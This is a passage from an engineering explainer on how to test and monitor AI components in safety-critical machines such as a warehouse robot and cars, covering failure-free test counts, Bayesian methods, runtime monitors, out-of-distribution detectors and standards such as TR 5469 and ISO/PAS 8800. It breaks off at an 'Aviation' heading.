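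Fixing bugs during testing doesn't solve the problem, because the common bugs turn up first and the rare ones take longer and longer to find. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from the testing of a command and control system, the total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), reviewing the debate in *Validation of ultra-high dependability… – 20 years on*, say that the limit described in these papers depends on the system, the evidence and the budget. They reject the reading, often found in citations, that the papers set a numerical ceiling, such as a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per demand. They also note that fast computers now make very long simulated tests practical. An assessor then has to ask whether the test equipment works properly and whether the test oracle,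 the information used to decide whether a test has passed, can be trusted.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the software part of IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, and highly recommends it for safety validation at SIL 4. Another part of the standard states that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way, so the recommendation is strongest where the testing is least feasible. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) sensibly argues that quantifying reliability won't be practical for all software, but that where it is, developers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

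### Can prior evidence shorten the test?

Bayesian inference lets an engineer include what she knew before testing, which the zero-failure formula leaves out. She expresses her beliefs about the failure probability as a distribution, called the prior, and updates it with the test results. But she has to specify a complete distribution, even though she may be able to justify only one or two facts about it. When the tests produce few or no failures, the details she couldn't justify can determine the result.

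Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) introduced conservative Bayesian inference in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. The engineer states only the prior beliefs she can defend. Of all the priors that fit those beliefs, the method uses the one that gives the least favourable result.

Suppose she is 80 per cent confident, before any testing, that the robot stops late in at most one in 100 million encounters, which is ten times better than the pass mark. For a test without failures, the worst prior that fits puts the whole 80 per cent exactly at one in 100 million and the remaining 20 per cent just above the pass mark. After *n* encounters without a late stop, her confidence that the robot meets the mark is at least:

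0.8(1 − 10⁻⁸)ⁿ / [0.8(1 − 10⁻⁸)ⁿ + 0.2(1 − 10⁻⁷)ⁿ]

This reaches 95 per cent after about 17 million encounters. If she starts at 90 per cent, she needs about 8 million. If she starts at 50 per cent, she needs about 33 million, which is more than the classical formula requires. (The comparison is loose, since the Bayesian figure is a probability that the robot meets the mark.)

A failure increases the number of tests needed much more here than in the classical calculation. The worst prior now has to include a lowest possible failure rate, so suppose that no robot could do better than one late stop in ten billion encounters, because brakes sometimes break. After one late stop, the 80 per cent in the worst prior moves to that lowest rate, since such a good robot would hardly ever have produced the failure. The engineer then needs about 85 million encounters, five times as many as before.

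*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that this approach could reduce the mileage needed for self-driving cars to a feasible level if confidence is already fairly high. Salako and Muhammad (2025) extended the method to the probability that the software will run without failure in future, which operators may care about more (*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*).

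The weak point is the 80 per cent, which the engineer might base on a good record with similar systems. Littlewood and Strigini show that, for an observer with no other information, the probability that the next project succeeds after *n* successes out of *n* is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so three successes out of three would give her exactly 80 per cent. But to count an earlier network as a success, someone must know that it stopped late less than once in 100 million encounters, and that takes far more operation than the test she is trying to shorten. For self-driving cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest a more promising basis for the figure, a simple safety subsystem without machine learning that engineers can verify by conventional means.

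### Redundancy and formal proof

Another reply to the 1993 papers is to combine two channels, so that neither has to be extremely reliable. Suppose the depth network stops the robot late in one of 10,000 encounters, and a laser scanner does so in one of 1,000. If the two fail independently, both are late in one of ten million encounters. About 30,000 tests could support the figure for the network, and about 3,000 the figure for the scanner.

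This depends on failures being independent. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who had 27 versions of a program written and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini suggest this is because some inputs are harder than others for everyone. For example, a worker crouching behind a trolley may be hard for both a camera and a laser to detect.

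If the scanner is late in one in 100 encounters that the network gets wrong, the joint rate is one in a million, ten times the limit. To rule this out by testing, the engineer would have to show that the scanner is late in at most one in 1,000 such encounters. That takes about 3,000 network failures. At one failure per 10,000 encounters, she would need 30 million encounters, as many as she needed originally. She could stage difficult scenes to get failures faster, but then she would have to argue that the staged failures resemble the natural ones.

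Formal proof can reduce what has to be tested. For example, engineers may be able to prove that the robot's braking logic always commands a stop when the distance falls below 3.3 metres, which leaves only the distance itself to test. Littlewood and Strigini accept this use but point out that a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. In their 2011 review they add that nobody collects figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. Proofs about the network itself are mostly local, so testing still has to cover most encounters.

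### Assumptions that AI components strain

The formula assumes independent tests, but camera frames from the same encounter are not independent. The robot's camera records 20 frames per second, so a two-second encounter produces 40 frames of nearly the same scene. A standard correction from survey statistics divides the number of frames by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of frames per encounter and ρ is the correlation between their results. The camera collects 30 million frames in about 17 days, but with *m* = 40 and ρ = 0.9 they are equivalent to about 830,000 independent frames, too few to justify a manufacturer's claim of a pass.

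Counting encounters is better, but they aren't fully independent either, because the same dozen workers may walk past under the same lamps all winter. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, worked out how doubt about independence affects a reliability claim. Their model has two unknowns, the probability *x* that a test fails and the probability λ that a failure is followed by another. The tests are independent if λ equals *x*, while failures and successes both cluster if λ is larger.

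In one example, an assessor starts out 75 per cent confident that some software fails on at most one in 100,000 demands, and wants to claim that it fails on at most one in 10,000. If the assessor is sure that the tests are independent, every pass increases confidence. If the assessor has some doubt about independence, confidence rises at first and then falls, even though no test ever fails. A very long run of passes starts to look suspicious, because the test cases may all have been easy or the oracle may be missing failures. A few isolated failures can support more confidence than none, since they show that the tests can find failures and that one outcome doesn't determine all the others.

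Confidence doesn't fall in this way when the software might contain no faults at all, but it does have a ceiling. If an assessor is 70 per cent confident that a simple reactor protection system is fault-free and gives clustering a 10 per cent chance, no amount of failure-free testing can justify more than about 87.5 per cent confidence. Salako and Zhao don't extend this exception to self-driving cars, because software that relies on machine learning can't be expected to be fault-free, and the same surely goes for the robot's network.

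Test data also have to match the conditions of use. Thirty million encounters on dry floors, for example, provide no evidence about performance on wet floors. Strictly, the engineer should draw encounters at random, with each kind as likely to be drawn as it is to occur in the warehouse.

The test also needs an oracle that labels each encounter correctly. If the oracle misses one late stop in ten at random, the engineer needs 33 million encounters instead of 30 million. If it always misses the same kind, such as a stop that is late because the person was crouching, no number of tests will reveal the problem. An oracle that wrongly reports a late stop once in a million encounters would produce about 30 apparent failures in a test that allows none, and somebody would have to investigate every one.

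Labels are especially hard to assign when the system's own action changes what happens next. If the robot stops and nobody is hurt, the stop may or may not have been necessary. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) discusses this problem for a monitor in a self-driving car. An analyst has to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention, and the answer depends on the simulation.

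Salako and Muhammad are mainly concerned with records that lack detail. They use an illustrative log of 50,000 decisions with two false alarms and two missed dangers. If the log recorded only that four decisions were wrong, the number of missed dangers could be anything from zero to four, and the 95 per cent upper limit on their rate anything from about 6 to 18 in 100,000. They show that attempts to use such coarse data conservatively can still lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

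Finally, the formula applies only to a network that stays the same. A developer who retrains every month will never accumulate 30 million encounters on one version. Zhao and colleagues' version of conservative Bayesian inference carries some evidence over if the engineer can justify some confidence about how the old and new failure rates are related. That confidence is hard to justify for neural networks because retraining can change any part of their behaviour.

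### What TR 5469 says about test data

TR 5469 doesn't contain the zero-failure formula, but several clauses call for something like it. According to clause 9.3.3 in the Bureau of Indian Standards reprint, testers should be able to answer four questions:

- Do the data include every safety-relevant scenario from the hazard analysis?
- For each risk, do they cover all reasonable variations of the situations that cause it?
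- For each of those situations, are there enough tests, and are they diverse enough?
- Are the results stable for inputs that a person would put in the same group?

The amount of test data depends on the intended probability of risk mitigation, the amount of data needed for training, and the complexity of the operational domain. The zero-failure formula accounts for only the first of these. Under clause 9.3.4, the number of tests determines how far a metric can be trusted at a stated confidence level, such as 95 per cent. Clause 9.4.3 applies the same reasoning to databases for testing person detection. Clause 10.2.5 states that statistics can provide a confidence interval for the error rate under a given distribution of inputs, but not a hard upper bound.

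The same clause gives no formula for its advice to include rare but severe events in proportion to their risk, but the arithmetic is simple. Suppose crouching workers account for 1 per cent of encounters, and the engineer rates a collision with one of them as 11 times as severe as other collisions. Their share of the tests should be:

(0.01 × 11) / (0.01 × 11 + 0.99 × 1) = 0.10

She runs 10,000 tests, this time looking for bad frames, the overestimates of more than 15 centimetres, because they are common enough to count:

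| Scene | Share in use | Share of tests | Tests | Bad frames | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crouching worker | 1% | 10% | 1,000 | 8 | 0.1 |
| All others | 99% | 90% | 9,000 | 9 | 1.1 |

The raw rate is 17 in 10,000, or 0.17 per cent. That is too high as an estimate for the warehouse, because the test had ten times too many crouching workers. To correct it, she multiplies each bad frame by a weight, which is the scene's share in use divided by its share of the tests:

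(8 × 0.1 + 9 × 1.1) / 10,000 = 0.107 per cent

The weighted figure estimates how often a bad frame occurs. The raw figure reflects how much harm bad frames could do, because severe cases are overrepresented in the test, and she can use it to compare two networks tested on the same mix. She still needs the separate result for crouching workers, which is 0.8 per cent and by far the worst in the test. The correction also fails if her figure for the share in use is wrong, or if the staged crouching workers are easier to see than real ones.

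### Simulation and importance sampling

If staging one encounter takes a minute, 30 million would take 57 years, so most of them would have to be simulated. According to TR 5469, a simulator can produce scenes that would be dangerous to stage, give the exact true distance, and inject combinations of faults that nobody could arrange in a real warehouse.

The simulator needs its own validation, however, before anyone relies on its results for approval. In the report, this validation covers whether the simulator suits the purpose, whether it can reveal the relevant faults, whether its code is correct, and how closely its output matches reality, as measured by physical tests. A simulator used for the depth network would also need evidence that its images are realistic, because a network may recognise rendered workers more easily than real ones.

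TR 5469 lists importance sampling as one way to choose scenarios but doesn't explain it. The method extends the reweighting above from a few scene types to a continuous range of conditions. The engineer makes dangerous conditions common in the simulation and then gives each resulting failure a small weight.

The robot brakes when it estimates that a person is 3.3 metres away. Even with a perfect estimate, the robot can't stop in time if the person walks faster than 2.04 metres per second. Suppose walking speeds are normally distributed with a mean of 1.38 metres per second and a standard deviation of 0.12. Speeds above 2.04 are 5.5 standard deviations above the mean and occur about twice in 100 million encounters. Estimating this probability to within about 10 per cent by ordinary random simulation would take about 5 billion runs.

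Instead, the engineer draws speeds from a normal distribution centred on 2.04, so that half the runs end in a late stop. She weights each late stop by *f*(*v*)/*g*(*v*), where *f* is the real density of speed *v* and *g* is the density she drew from. A late stop at 2.10 metres per second, for example, has a weight of 1.7 × 10⁻⁸. The sum of the weights divided by the number of runs estimates the true probability of a late stop, and about 630 runs give the same precision as the 5 billion.

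Importance sampling needs far fewer simulated runs, but it doesn't reduce the need for real observations, because the estimate is only as accurate as *f*. Warehouse workers sometimes run. If someone runs towards the robot in one of every million encounters, the true rate of late stops is about 50 times the estimate, and more simulated runs would only make the wrong figure more precise. Salako and Muhammad (2026) similarly note that rare-event methods for self-driving cars typically need fully specified priors, detailed data or validated simulation models.

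### Choosing and stopping tests under ISO/IEC TS 42119-2

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025), or TS 42119-2, is the final draft of a newer technical specification for testing AI in general. It went to a vote in the summer of 2025. It applies the ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 series on software testing to AI systems, with both requirements and guidance.

The document takes a risk-based approach, in which testers first identify the risks of the system and of its development and maintenance, then choose techniques to suit them. It covers specialist tests for data quality and AI models, test design techniques and coverage measures, and an annex gives an example risk assessment. For the robot, a tester might identify glare as a risk and then test whether the training data include enough examples of low sun.

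No heading in its contents list covers sample size or when to stop testing. The engineer would have to write a stopping rule into her own test plan, including how many late stops she allows and which changes to the robot restart the count. A coverage measure alone can't supply this rule, because 27 scenes can satisfy the robot's pass mark for combinations of hazards, while its pass mark for late stops requires 30 million encounters of each scene type.

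## Can runtime monitoring make up for unpredictable outputs?

Few manufacturers can observe 30 million encounters before they sell a robot. They can instead accept that the depth network will sometimes be wrong and add a safeguard that keeps its errors from causing harm. TR 5469, in the Bureau of Indian Standards reprint, describes an architecture that tolerates failures as preferable to one that relies only on better AI. People then need reliable assumptions about the safeguard rather than about every distance the network estimates.

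### Backups, limits and votes

Clause 10.2.1 describes three architectures, which designers can use separately or together.

One approach uses a monitor that switches to a simpler backup when it detects a possible failure. The backup can be another controller or a basic action such as cutting the power. For the warehouse robot, the monitor could check each camera image, and the backup could be braking to a standstill. The engineer then has to predict how many of the network's errors the monitor misses, how quickly it reacts, and whether the backup is safe in the situations that trigger it, but doesn't have to predict the individual errors.

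Another approach uses a supervisor, sometimes called a safety cage, that limits the AI component's outputs to a safe range. Suppose a second network selects the robot's speed, while a laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest obstacle. With the braking figures from the protective stop, a robot moving at 1 metre per second needs 2.75 metres to stop for an approaching person, and 1.45 metres at half that speed. Conventional code can calculate the highest safe speed for each distance and reduce the network's selected speed to that limit whenever it is higher. The network's outputs can then be completely unpredictable, provided that the scanner, the code and the brakes work predictably.

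The limit also has to allow for the robot's inertia, because slowing from 1 to 0.5 metres per second takes half a second however quickly the limit changes. TR 5469 mentions barrier functions for this. They define a set of states, here combinations of speed and distance, that the robot can't leave while the supervisor is in control.

The remaining architecture uses several models and a vote. Suppose three networks each label one in 100 occupied braking zones as clear. If their errors are independent, at least two are wrong together with probability:

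3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298

That is about one in 3,400. But if a tenth of each network's errors come from scenes that all three get wrong, the rate is about one in 800. The engineer therefore has to predict how often the networks fail together. TR 5469 suggests using different teams, labelling rules, training data and sensors to make this rarer. It also suggests using simulation to show that redundant networks have no common cause of failure. That seems optimistic, since a simulation includes only the causes that somebody thought of.

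In all of these designs, an error by the network no longer leads directly to a hazard, so the acceptance criterion has to apply to the network and its backup together. The network could far exceed the limit of one late stop in ten million encounters and the robot could still meet it. If the backup is poor, the robot could also fail to meet the limit even though the network does.

*Learning-Based Error Detection System for Advanced Vehicle Instrument Cluster Rendering* (2024) shows why it can be hard to get evidence that a system and its monitor are safe enough together. The monitor checks whether a car's display shows the warning lights correctly. A checksum can provably detect every single-pixel error, but makes it difficult to overlay other graphics on the lights. A learned monitor allows overlays, but the developers have to show that its combination with the display is safe enough. They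 searched for corrupted images that the monitor would accept and found some, although these looked like random pixels and a driver would easily notice them.

### What a monitor can observe

An input monitor looks for out-of-distribution (OOD) data, meaning data unlike the training data. Simple limits on each property are unlikely to catch all such data, because they can miss new combinations. For example, the robot's training images may include dark aisles and wet floors but no dark aisle with a wet floor.

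An output monitor checks whether each output is plausible. If the estimated distance to a person jumps from two metres to four between frames 0.05 seconds apart, the person would have had to move at 40 metres per second, so at least one estimate is wrong. But this check would accept an estimate that is two metres too long in every frame.

An internal-state monitor compares the network's intermediate values with those it produced when its output was correct. This can reveal problems that aren't visible in the image or the distance. However, the monitor depends on the network it is supposed to check.

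Output limits work better for control than for perception. Conventional code can check whether a speed is safe, but there is no simple alternative to a neural network for finding a person in an image. If the monitor is also a neural network, TR 5469 says designers should consider how independent the two networks are.

### How many errors get through?

The rate of undetected errors is:

P(undetected error) = P(error) × P(monitor misses it, given an error)

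If a model errs once in 100 demands and the monitor misses one error in 100, one demand in 10,000 results in an undetected error. If the monitor misses half of the errors, the rate is one in 200.

The second probability has to be measured on the model's actual errors. A monitor might catch 99 per cent of artificially blurred images but only half of the errors that low sun causes, because glare affects both the monitor and the network. As with two redundant channels, measuring this probability takes about as many demands as testing the combination directly. If the model errs once in 100 demands and the miss rate must be below 1 per cent, about 30,000 demands are needed.

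A monitor's miss rate can also change when the system it monitors changes, even if the monitor stays the same. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated robot arm that had to place a cube in a tray. A fixed vision-language model judged from a picture whether the arm had succeeded. Training raised the arm's success rate from 66.8 to 97.0 per cent. In some failures, called "hovers", the arm still held the cube above the tray floor. The model wrongly accepted 31.1 per cent of hovers without training and 50.0 per cent with it.

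The rim of the tray explains much of the difference. In a separate test, the judge accepted none of 160 hovers above the rim but 148 of 160 below it, where the rim can hide the gap under the cube. After training, a larger share of the remaining hovers were below the rim. The robot was still safer overall, since undetected hovers fell from 5.0 to 0.9 per cent of attempts. But multiplying the new, lower error rate by the old miss rate would have underestimated how many undetected hovers remained. An earlier set of test images had included no hovers below the rim in this setting, and the judge had made no mistakes on it.

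Whoever builds the model may also share its blind spots. In *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), AI agents wrote programs to play the video game Seaquest, and some of the programs included checks for their own failures. When the researchers changed the game in ways the agents hadn't seen, these checks missed 59 per cent of the failures, while a general monitor missed 3 per cent. When the agents were explicitly asked for a monitor and shown examples of failures, their monitors missed 24 per cent.

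### Uncertainty wrappers

Most monitors accept or reject an output. An uncertainty wrapper, developed by Michael Kläs and colleagues at Fraunhofer IESE, attaches to each output a limit on its probability of error. TR 5469 mentions wrappers as an aid to automated and human decisions. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, for example, uses one to help people decide whether to rely on a model's results in flow cytometry, a technique for analysing cells.

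Besides the decision tree that sorts inputs by quality, a wrapper can include a scope model, which checks whether the network is being used where its developers intended. For a network for German traffic signs, the scope model could check the car's location. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) calls the wrapper's upper confidence limit a "dependable" estimate. The robot could brake whenever this limit was too high.

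*Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) tested an uncertainty wrapper that uses several images of the same object. The study started with 1,307 series of photographs of German traffic signs, taken as a car approached, and added realistic rain, darkness, dirt and other defects. The network misread 7.89 per cent of the test images. A majority vote over the images so far, up to ten, reduced the error rate to 5.57 per cent on average and to 3.69 per cent at the tenth image. If errors had been independent at the original rate, a vote over ten images would have been wrong less than once in 1,000 times.

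The wrapper's decision tree used facts about the series, such as how many earlier readings agreed with the current vote. For 65.9 per cent of cases, it could put an upper limit of 0.72 per cent on the probability of error, at 99.9 per cent confidence. A simpler method multiplied the error probabilities of the individual images, so that two estimates of 10 per cent became 1 per cent. This method was badly overconfident because it treated the errors as independent, when dirt on the lens affects every image in a series.

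All the study's test images were within scope, so it left out the scope model, which narrows the guarantee. The study also made 28 altered versions of each calibration series, and these aren't independent of one another. If the guaranteed limit comes from the usual formula for independent cases, it is probably somewhat too low.

Stricter limits on the error rate need much more data. At 99.9 per cent confidence, 200 error-free images in a branch of the tree show only that the branch's error rate is at most 3.4 per cent. Showing that it is at most one in ten million would take about 69 million error-free images. A wrapper can therefore help the robot decide when to use its backup, but it can't provide the evidence for the late-stop mark by itself.

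### How well does out-of-distribution detection work?

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores how unfamiliar each input is and rejects those that score above a threshold. Lin and Dutta (2025) point out in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* that an unfamiliar input doesn't necessarily lead to an unsafe action, so their monitor predicts collisions directly. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) similarly trains a monitor to predict whether a pedestrian detector will miss anyone, rather than whether the image is unfamiliar.

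Recent benchmarks give little reason to choose a detector by its reputation. In *SABRE* (2026), the detector MCM scored 97.7 on one set of natural photos but 31.2 on images of tissue. The second score is worse than guessing, because MCM tended to rate normal tissue as more unusual than real outliers. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) also found that the best detector changes from one domain to another.

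A detector with a good average score can also perform poorly at the threshold a safety engineer needs. *ICONIC-444* (2026), a benchmark of 3.1 million images, reports that an AUROC above 90 per cent doesn't guarantee good performance at that threshold. Existing detectors let through too many unfamiliar images when they had to accept 95 or 99 per cent of the normal ones.

Results are even weaker for catching a robot's actual failures. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) tested five OOD detectors on a robot control model. Their balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failures caught and the share of successes accepted, was between 0.54 and 0.70, where guessing gives 0.5. One reached 0.78 on some tasks with a real robot. For vehicle movement prediction, *Forecasting the Past* (2026) raised the AUROC for detecting shifts from 56.8 to about 71.0 per cent on one dataset, which still leaves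 many mistakes.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of monitor on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the operational domain. The second compared the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and number of edges with those of the training images. The third checked the network's internal values. Without monitors, the network was wrong, by a fairly strict standard, on 20.2 per cent of 2,212 synthetic images.

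The table gives percentages of all images. The last column, calculated from the published figures, shows how many errors a monitor would catch if it rejected the same number of images at random.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Good images rejected | Errors caught at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational domain | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 4.1 |
| Image properties | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 3.9 |
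| Internal values | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 2.1 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 8.2 |

Together the monitors caught nearly half of the errors, but they also rejected 39 per cent of the good images. The error rate was 20.2 per cent across all images and only slightly lower, at 17.7 per cent, among those the monitors accepted. The first two monitors were barely better than chance at finding errors in this test, but they are meant to reject unfamiliar conditions as a precaution, which isn't quite the same task.

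The monitors were more useful when the researchers degraded the images. Under the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6 per cent of images. The internal-state monitor caught only about one in 17 of these errors, probably because the noise disturbed the values it relied on. The image-property monitor rejected every image, which is reasonable if the camera is broken. But under moderate frosted blur, it missed 85 per cent of the errors.

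These simple monitors were chosen to illustrate the approach, and better ones may exist. Dario and colleagues consider the availability too low for safety-critical use. A 2025 survey, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, found limited work on verifying OOD detectors in safety-critical fields and a lack of standard baselines outside image analysis.

### False alarms, unsafe backups and tight limits

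At 20 frames per second, a monitor that wrongly rejects one good frame in 1,000 will stop the robot about every 50 seconds if every rejection triggers the backup. Requiring several rejections in a row would reduce false alarms but also delay real ones. Frequent stops also make the robot less predictable for workers, who can't see why it stopped, and could tempt warehouse staff to switch the monitor off.

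False alarms can also create hazards. For example, a robot that brakes hard for no reason could drop a tall load on someone. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, defined the three measures that Dario and colleagues used: safety gain (the hazard removed), residual hazard (the hazard left) and availability cost (the useful work lost). In their general version, safety gain can be negative because of the hazards that false alarms create. They stress that the results apply only to the model and operational domain tested.

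A backup that is safe when the system is stationary may be unsafe when it is moving. TR 5469 states that the decision to switch should ensure that the system can still reach a safe state. A monitor that takes more than 0.21 seconds to detect a wrong distance can use up the protective stop's entire margin of 55 centimetres. Detection delay is therefore as important as the miss rate, and *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for learned control systems, reports both delay and accuracy.

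Limits can also be too tight. TR 5469 warns that simple output limits can make an AI component behave just like the limiter. If the supervisor always holds the robot to 0.5 metres per second, a fixed speed setting would do the same job without a network. The engineer can check for this by recording how often the supervisor overrides the network and how much time the network saves compared with a fixed speed.

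### When does drift trigger retesting?

Even a well-tested combination can become unsafe as conditions change. TR 5469 calls a distribution shift in service "data drift" when it makes performance worse. The cause might be a new season, a replacement sensor or different lighting. Concept drift is a change in the relationship between inputs and the correct output. TR 5469 says that concept drift comes with a change in the inputs, but the inputs stay the same in its own example of a machine that runs faster.

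The engineer can use the monitor's rejections to watch for data drift. Suppose it rejected 2 per cent of encounters during acceptance testing. She would then expect about 20 rejections in every 1,000 encounters in service, with a standard deviation of 4.4. If she sets the trigger at 34, chance alone would set it off in about one batch of 1,000 in 400, provided that encounters are independent. A count that high indicates that the test scenes may no longer represent the warehouse, though it doesn't prove that the network has become less accurate.

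The count won't reveal changes that the monitor can't detect, such as the faster machine, so the engineer also needs triggers that don't depend on the monitor, such as any change to the robot's speed, camera or site. She can also compare a sample of accepted distances with a reference measurement. TR 5469 recommends collecting field data to check whether performance targets are still being met, and intervening if the assumptions behind the safety case no longer hold.

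If the developers retrain the network, they also have to retest the monitor. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) found that newer training methods can make OOD detection worse, and that a model's calibration did not reliably predict how well detection would work. The retrained robot may make fewer errors, but the engineer needs new examples of its errors to measure how many the monitor misses.

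## What evidence do regulators and industry standards accept?

A manufacturer needs customers, assessors or regulators to accept its test results for the network and monitor. Cars, aircraft, medical devices and industrial machines each have their own rules, and the EU's AI Act adds another set. The rules differ in what a developer has to show about outputs, who sets the pass mark, and whether they explicitly mention predictability.

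### Road vehicles

Car makers work with three ISO documents. ISO 26262 deals with faults, ISO 21448 deals with inadequate performance, and ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both to AI. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) calls ISO/PAS 8800 the most comprehensive guidance of the three on the risks of machine learning.

*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) examines how an independent assessor could judge an AI-based estimator of the charge in an electric car's battery. The trained model falls under ISO/PAS 8800, while the ordinary code that prepares its inputs stays under ISO 26262. A wrong estimate can lead to overcharging and, in extreme cases, a battery fire, so a simple monitor without AI checks voltage and temperature and can block the estimator's output.

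If the monitor can intervene in every failure the network might have, all the safety requirements can apply to the monitor. Otherwise, some still apply to the network, and the assessor needs evidence about its outputs. Skoglund and colleagues start from the failures expected of any sensor, such as a constant offset, a reading stuck at a plausible value, or oscillation. Suitable evidence includes performance metrics with a confidence interval and tests in which engineers deliberately disturb the inputs. Underestimates matter most here because the worst hazard is a battery venting gas into the passenger compartment.

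ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), has no general pass mark for tests of predictability. According to its introduction, AI has too many applications and changes too fast for detailed requirements to ensure an acceptably low risk. The document therefore concentrates on principles for the assurance argument that each project must write.

Clause 9 covers the safety requirements on the AI system. It has about four pages on restricting "output insufficiencies" (9.5.4) and about one page on metrics, measurements and threshold design (9.5.5). An output insufficiency can occur without any fault, for instance when a network misses a pedestrian in low sun even though its code and hardware work correctly. According to Ansys' *Safety of AI/ML Systems in Road Vehicles* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells engineering software, developers derive requirements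 for the AI component from the vehicle's safety requirements. They also check which properties of the component, such as generalisation or robustness, need their own requirements.

The resulting requirement can be an upper limit on the rate of incorrect outputs, as in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*. Suppose a manufacturer decides that failures of an automatic emergency brake may lead to at most one collision with a pedestrian in ten million hours of driving. If a pedestrian steps into the car's path once in 1,000 hours, and the driver also fails to brake in a fifth of the cases that the network misses, the highest acceptable miss rate is:

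10⁻⁷ / (10⁻³ × 0.2) = 5 × 10⁻⁴

That is one pedestrian in 2,000. But *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already used ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to do this calculation and assigned the resulting error rate to the AI component. The paper argues that this assumption doesn't hold for Level 3 systems, in which the car drives itself under certain conditions and the driver takes over on request. The example suggests one reason. A Level 3 driver may be reading, so the factor of 0.2 rises towards 1 and the limit tightens towards one in 10,000. The manufacturer also has to count dangerous situations that the car's own driving creates, and it has no simple starting rate for these.

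The safety-related properties in ISO/PAS 8800 are a subset of those in ISO/IEC 22989, which gives predictability its own clause. The contents list of ISO/PAS 8800 has no separate heading for predictability, but the headings in the August 2024 draft include distributional shift, robust learning and confidence calibration. As with TR 5469, a manufacturer can address much of what makes outputs predictable without using the word "predictability".

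It also covers the period after sale, with clauses on periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument and on retraining, re-validation and re-approval. A car maker could use these clauses to justify drift triggers like those the robot's engineer set.

### Can a component need no safety level and still be unsafe?

ISO 26262 has its own scale, the automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), which run from A to D. Engineers set the level by how severe an injury could be, how often the situation arises, and how well the driver could control it. Components below level A are labelled QM ("quality management"), and many developers leave them out of the safety analysis.

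In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm argue that this is a mistake for AI. Their example is a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable motorways. A perception network decides whether the road is suitable. If it wrongly accepts a road, the driver may let go when the car still needs manual steering.

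The example gets a QM rating under ISO 26262 because the driver remains responsible for the car. But the possible injuries are severe and the driver has only a moderate ability to prevent them, so ISO 21448 requires the developers to assess the remaining risk against an acceptance criterion. Abbaspour and colleagues assume for illustration that the risk is too high, and add a requirement for different kinds of sensing to confirm that the car is on a permitted road.

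In the ASIL table that the paper reproduces, this combination of severity and controllability gives QM only if the situation is rare, a condition the example doesn't spell out. If drivers met the situation often, the same feature would be level A or B. Either way, a rating based on malfunctions gives no assurance that a working network is accurate enough.

### The revision of ISO/PAS 8800

ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision on 10 February 2026. The original plan was apparently to split it into two publicly available specifications, but both proposals were dropped, the second on 16 March. On 7 October 2026, ISO registered two projects for full International Standards instead.

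ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will contain definitions and concepts. Part 2 will contain the safety lifecycle and general requirements for any AI technology or application. Later parts can add details for particular methods, such as machine learning. Parts 1 and 2 are at the start of a process that usually takes about three years, so the 2024 edition will probably remain the reference for some time.

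The scope has also changed, from output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors in the 2024 edition to "AI errors" in the new series. The shorter phrase could make the series easier to use, or blur the distinction between a broken component and one that works as designed but isn't good enough. Metrics and thresholds depend on the method, so they may fit better in the later parts than in Part 2. Work on a separate technical report, DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, began in June 2026, and the report could give developers worked examples sooner.

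*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) examined language models in vehicles and found the existing solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete. ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on value alignment. A car maker that buys a language model can test and restrict its outputs, but can't inspect how the supplier trained it and has to ask the supplier for any evidence about training.

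The US standard UL 4600 covers the safety case for autonomous products. According to *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, it identifies non-determinism as a difficulty with neural networks and requires a rigorous justification of safety claims.

### Aviation

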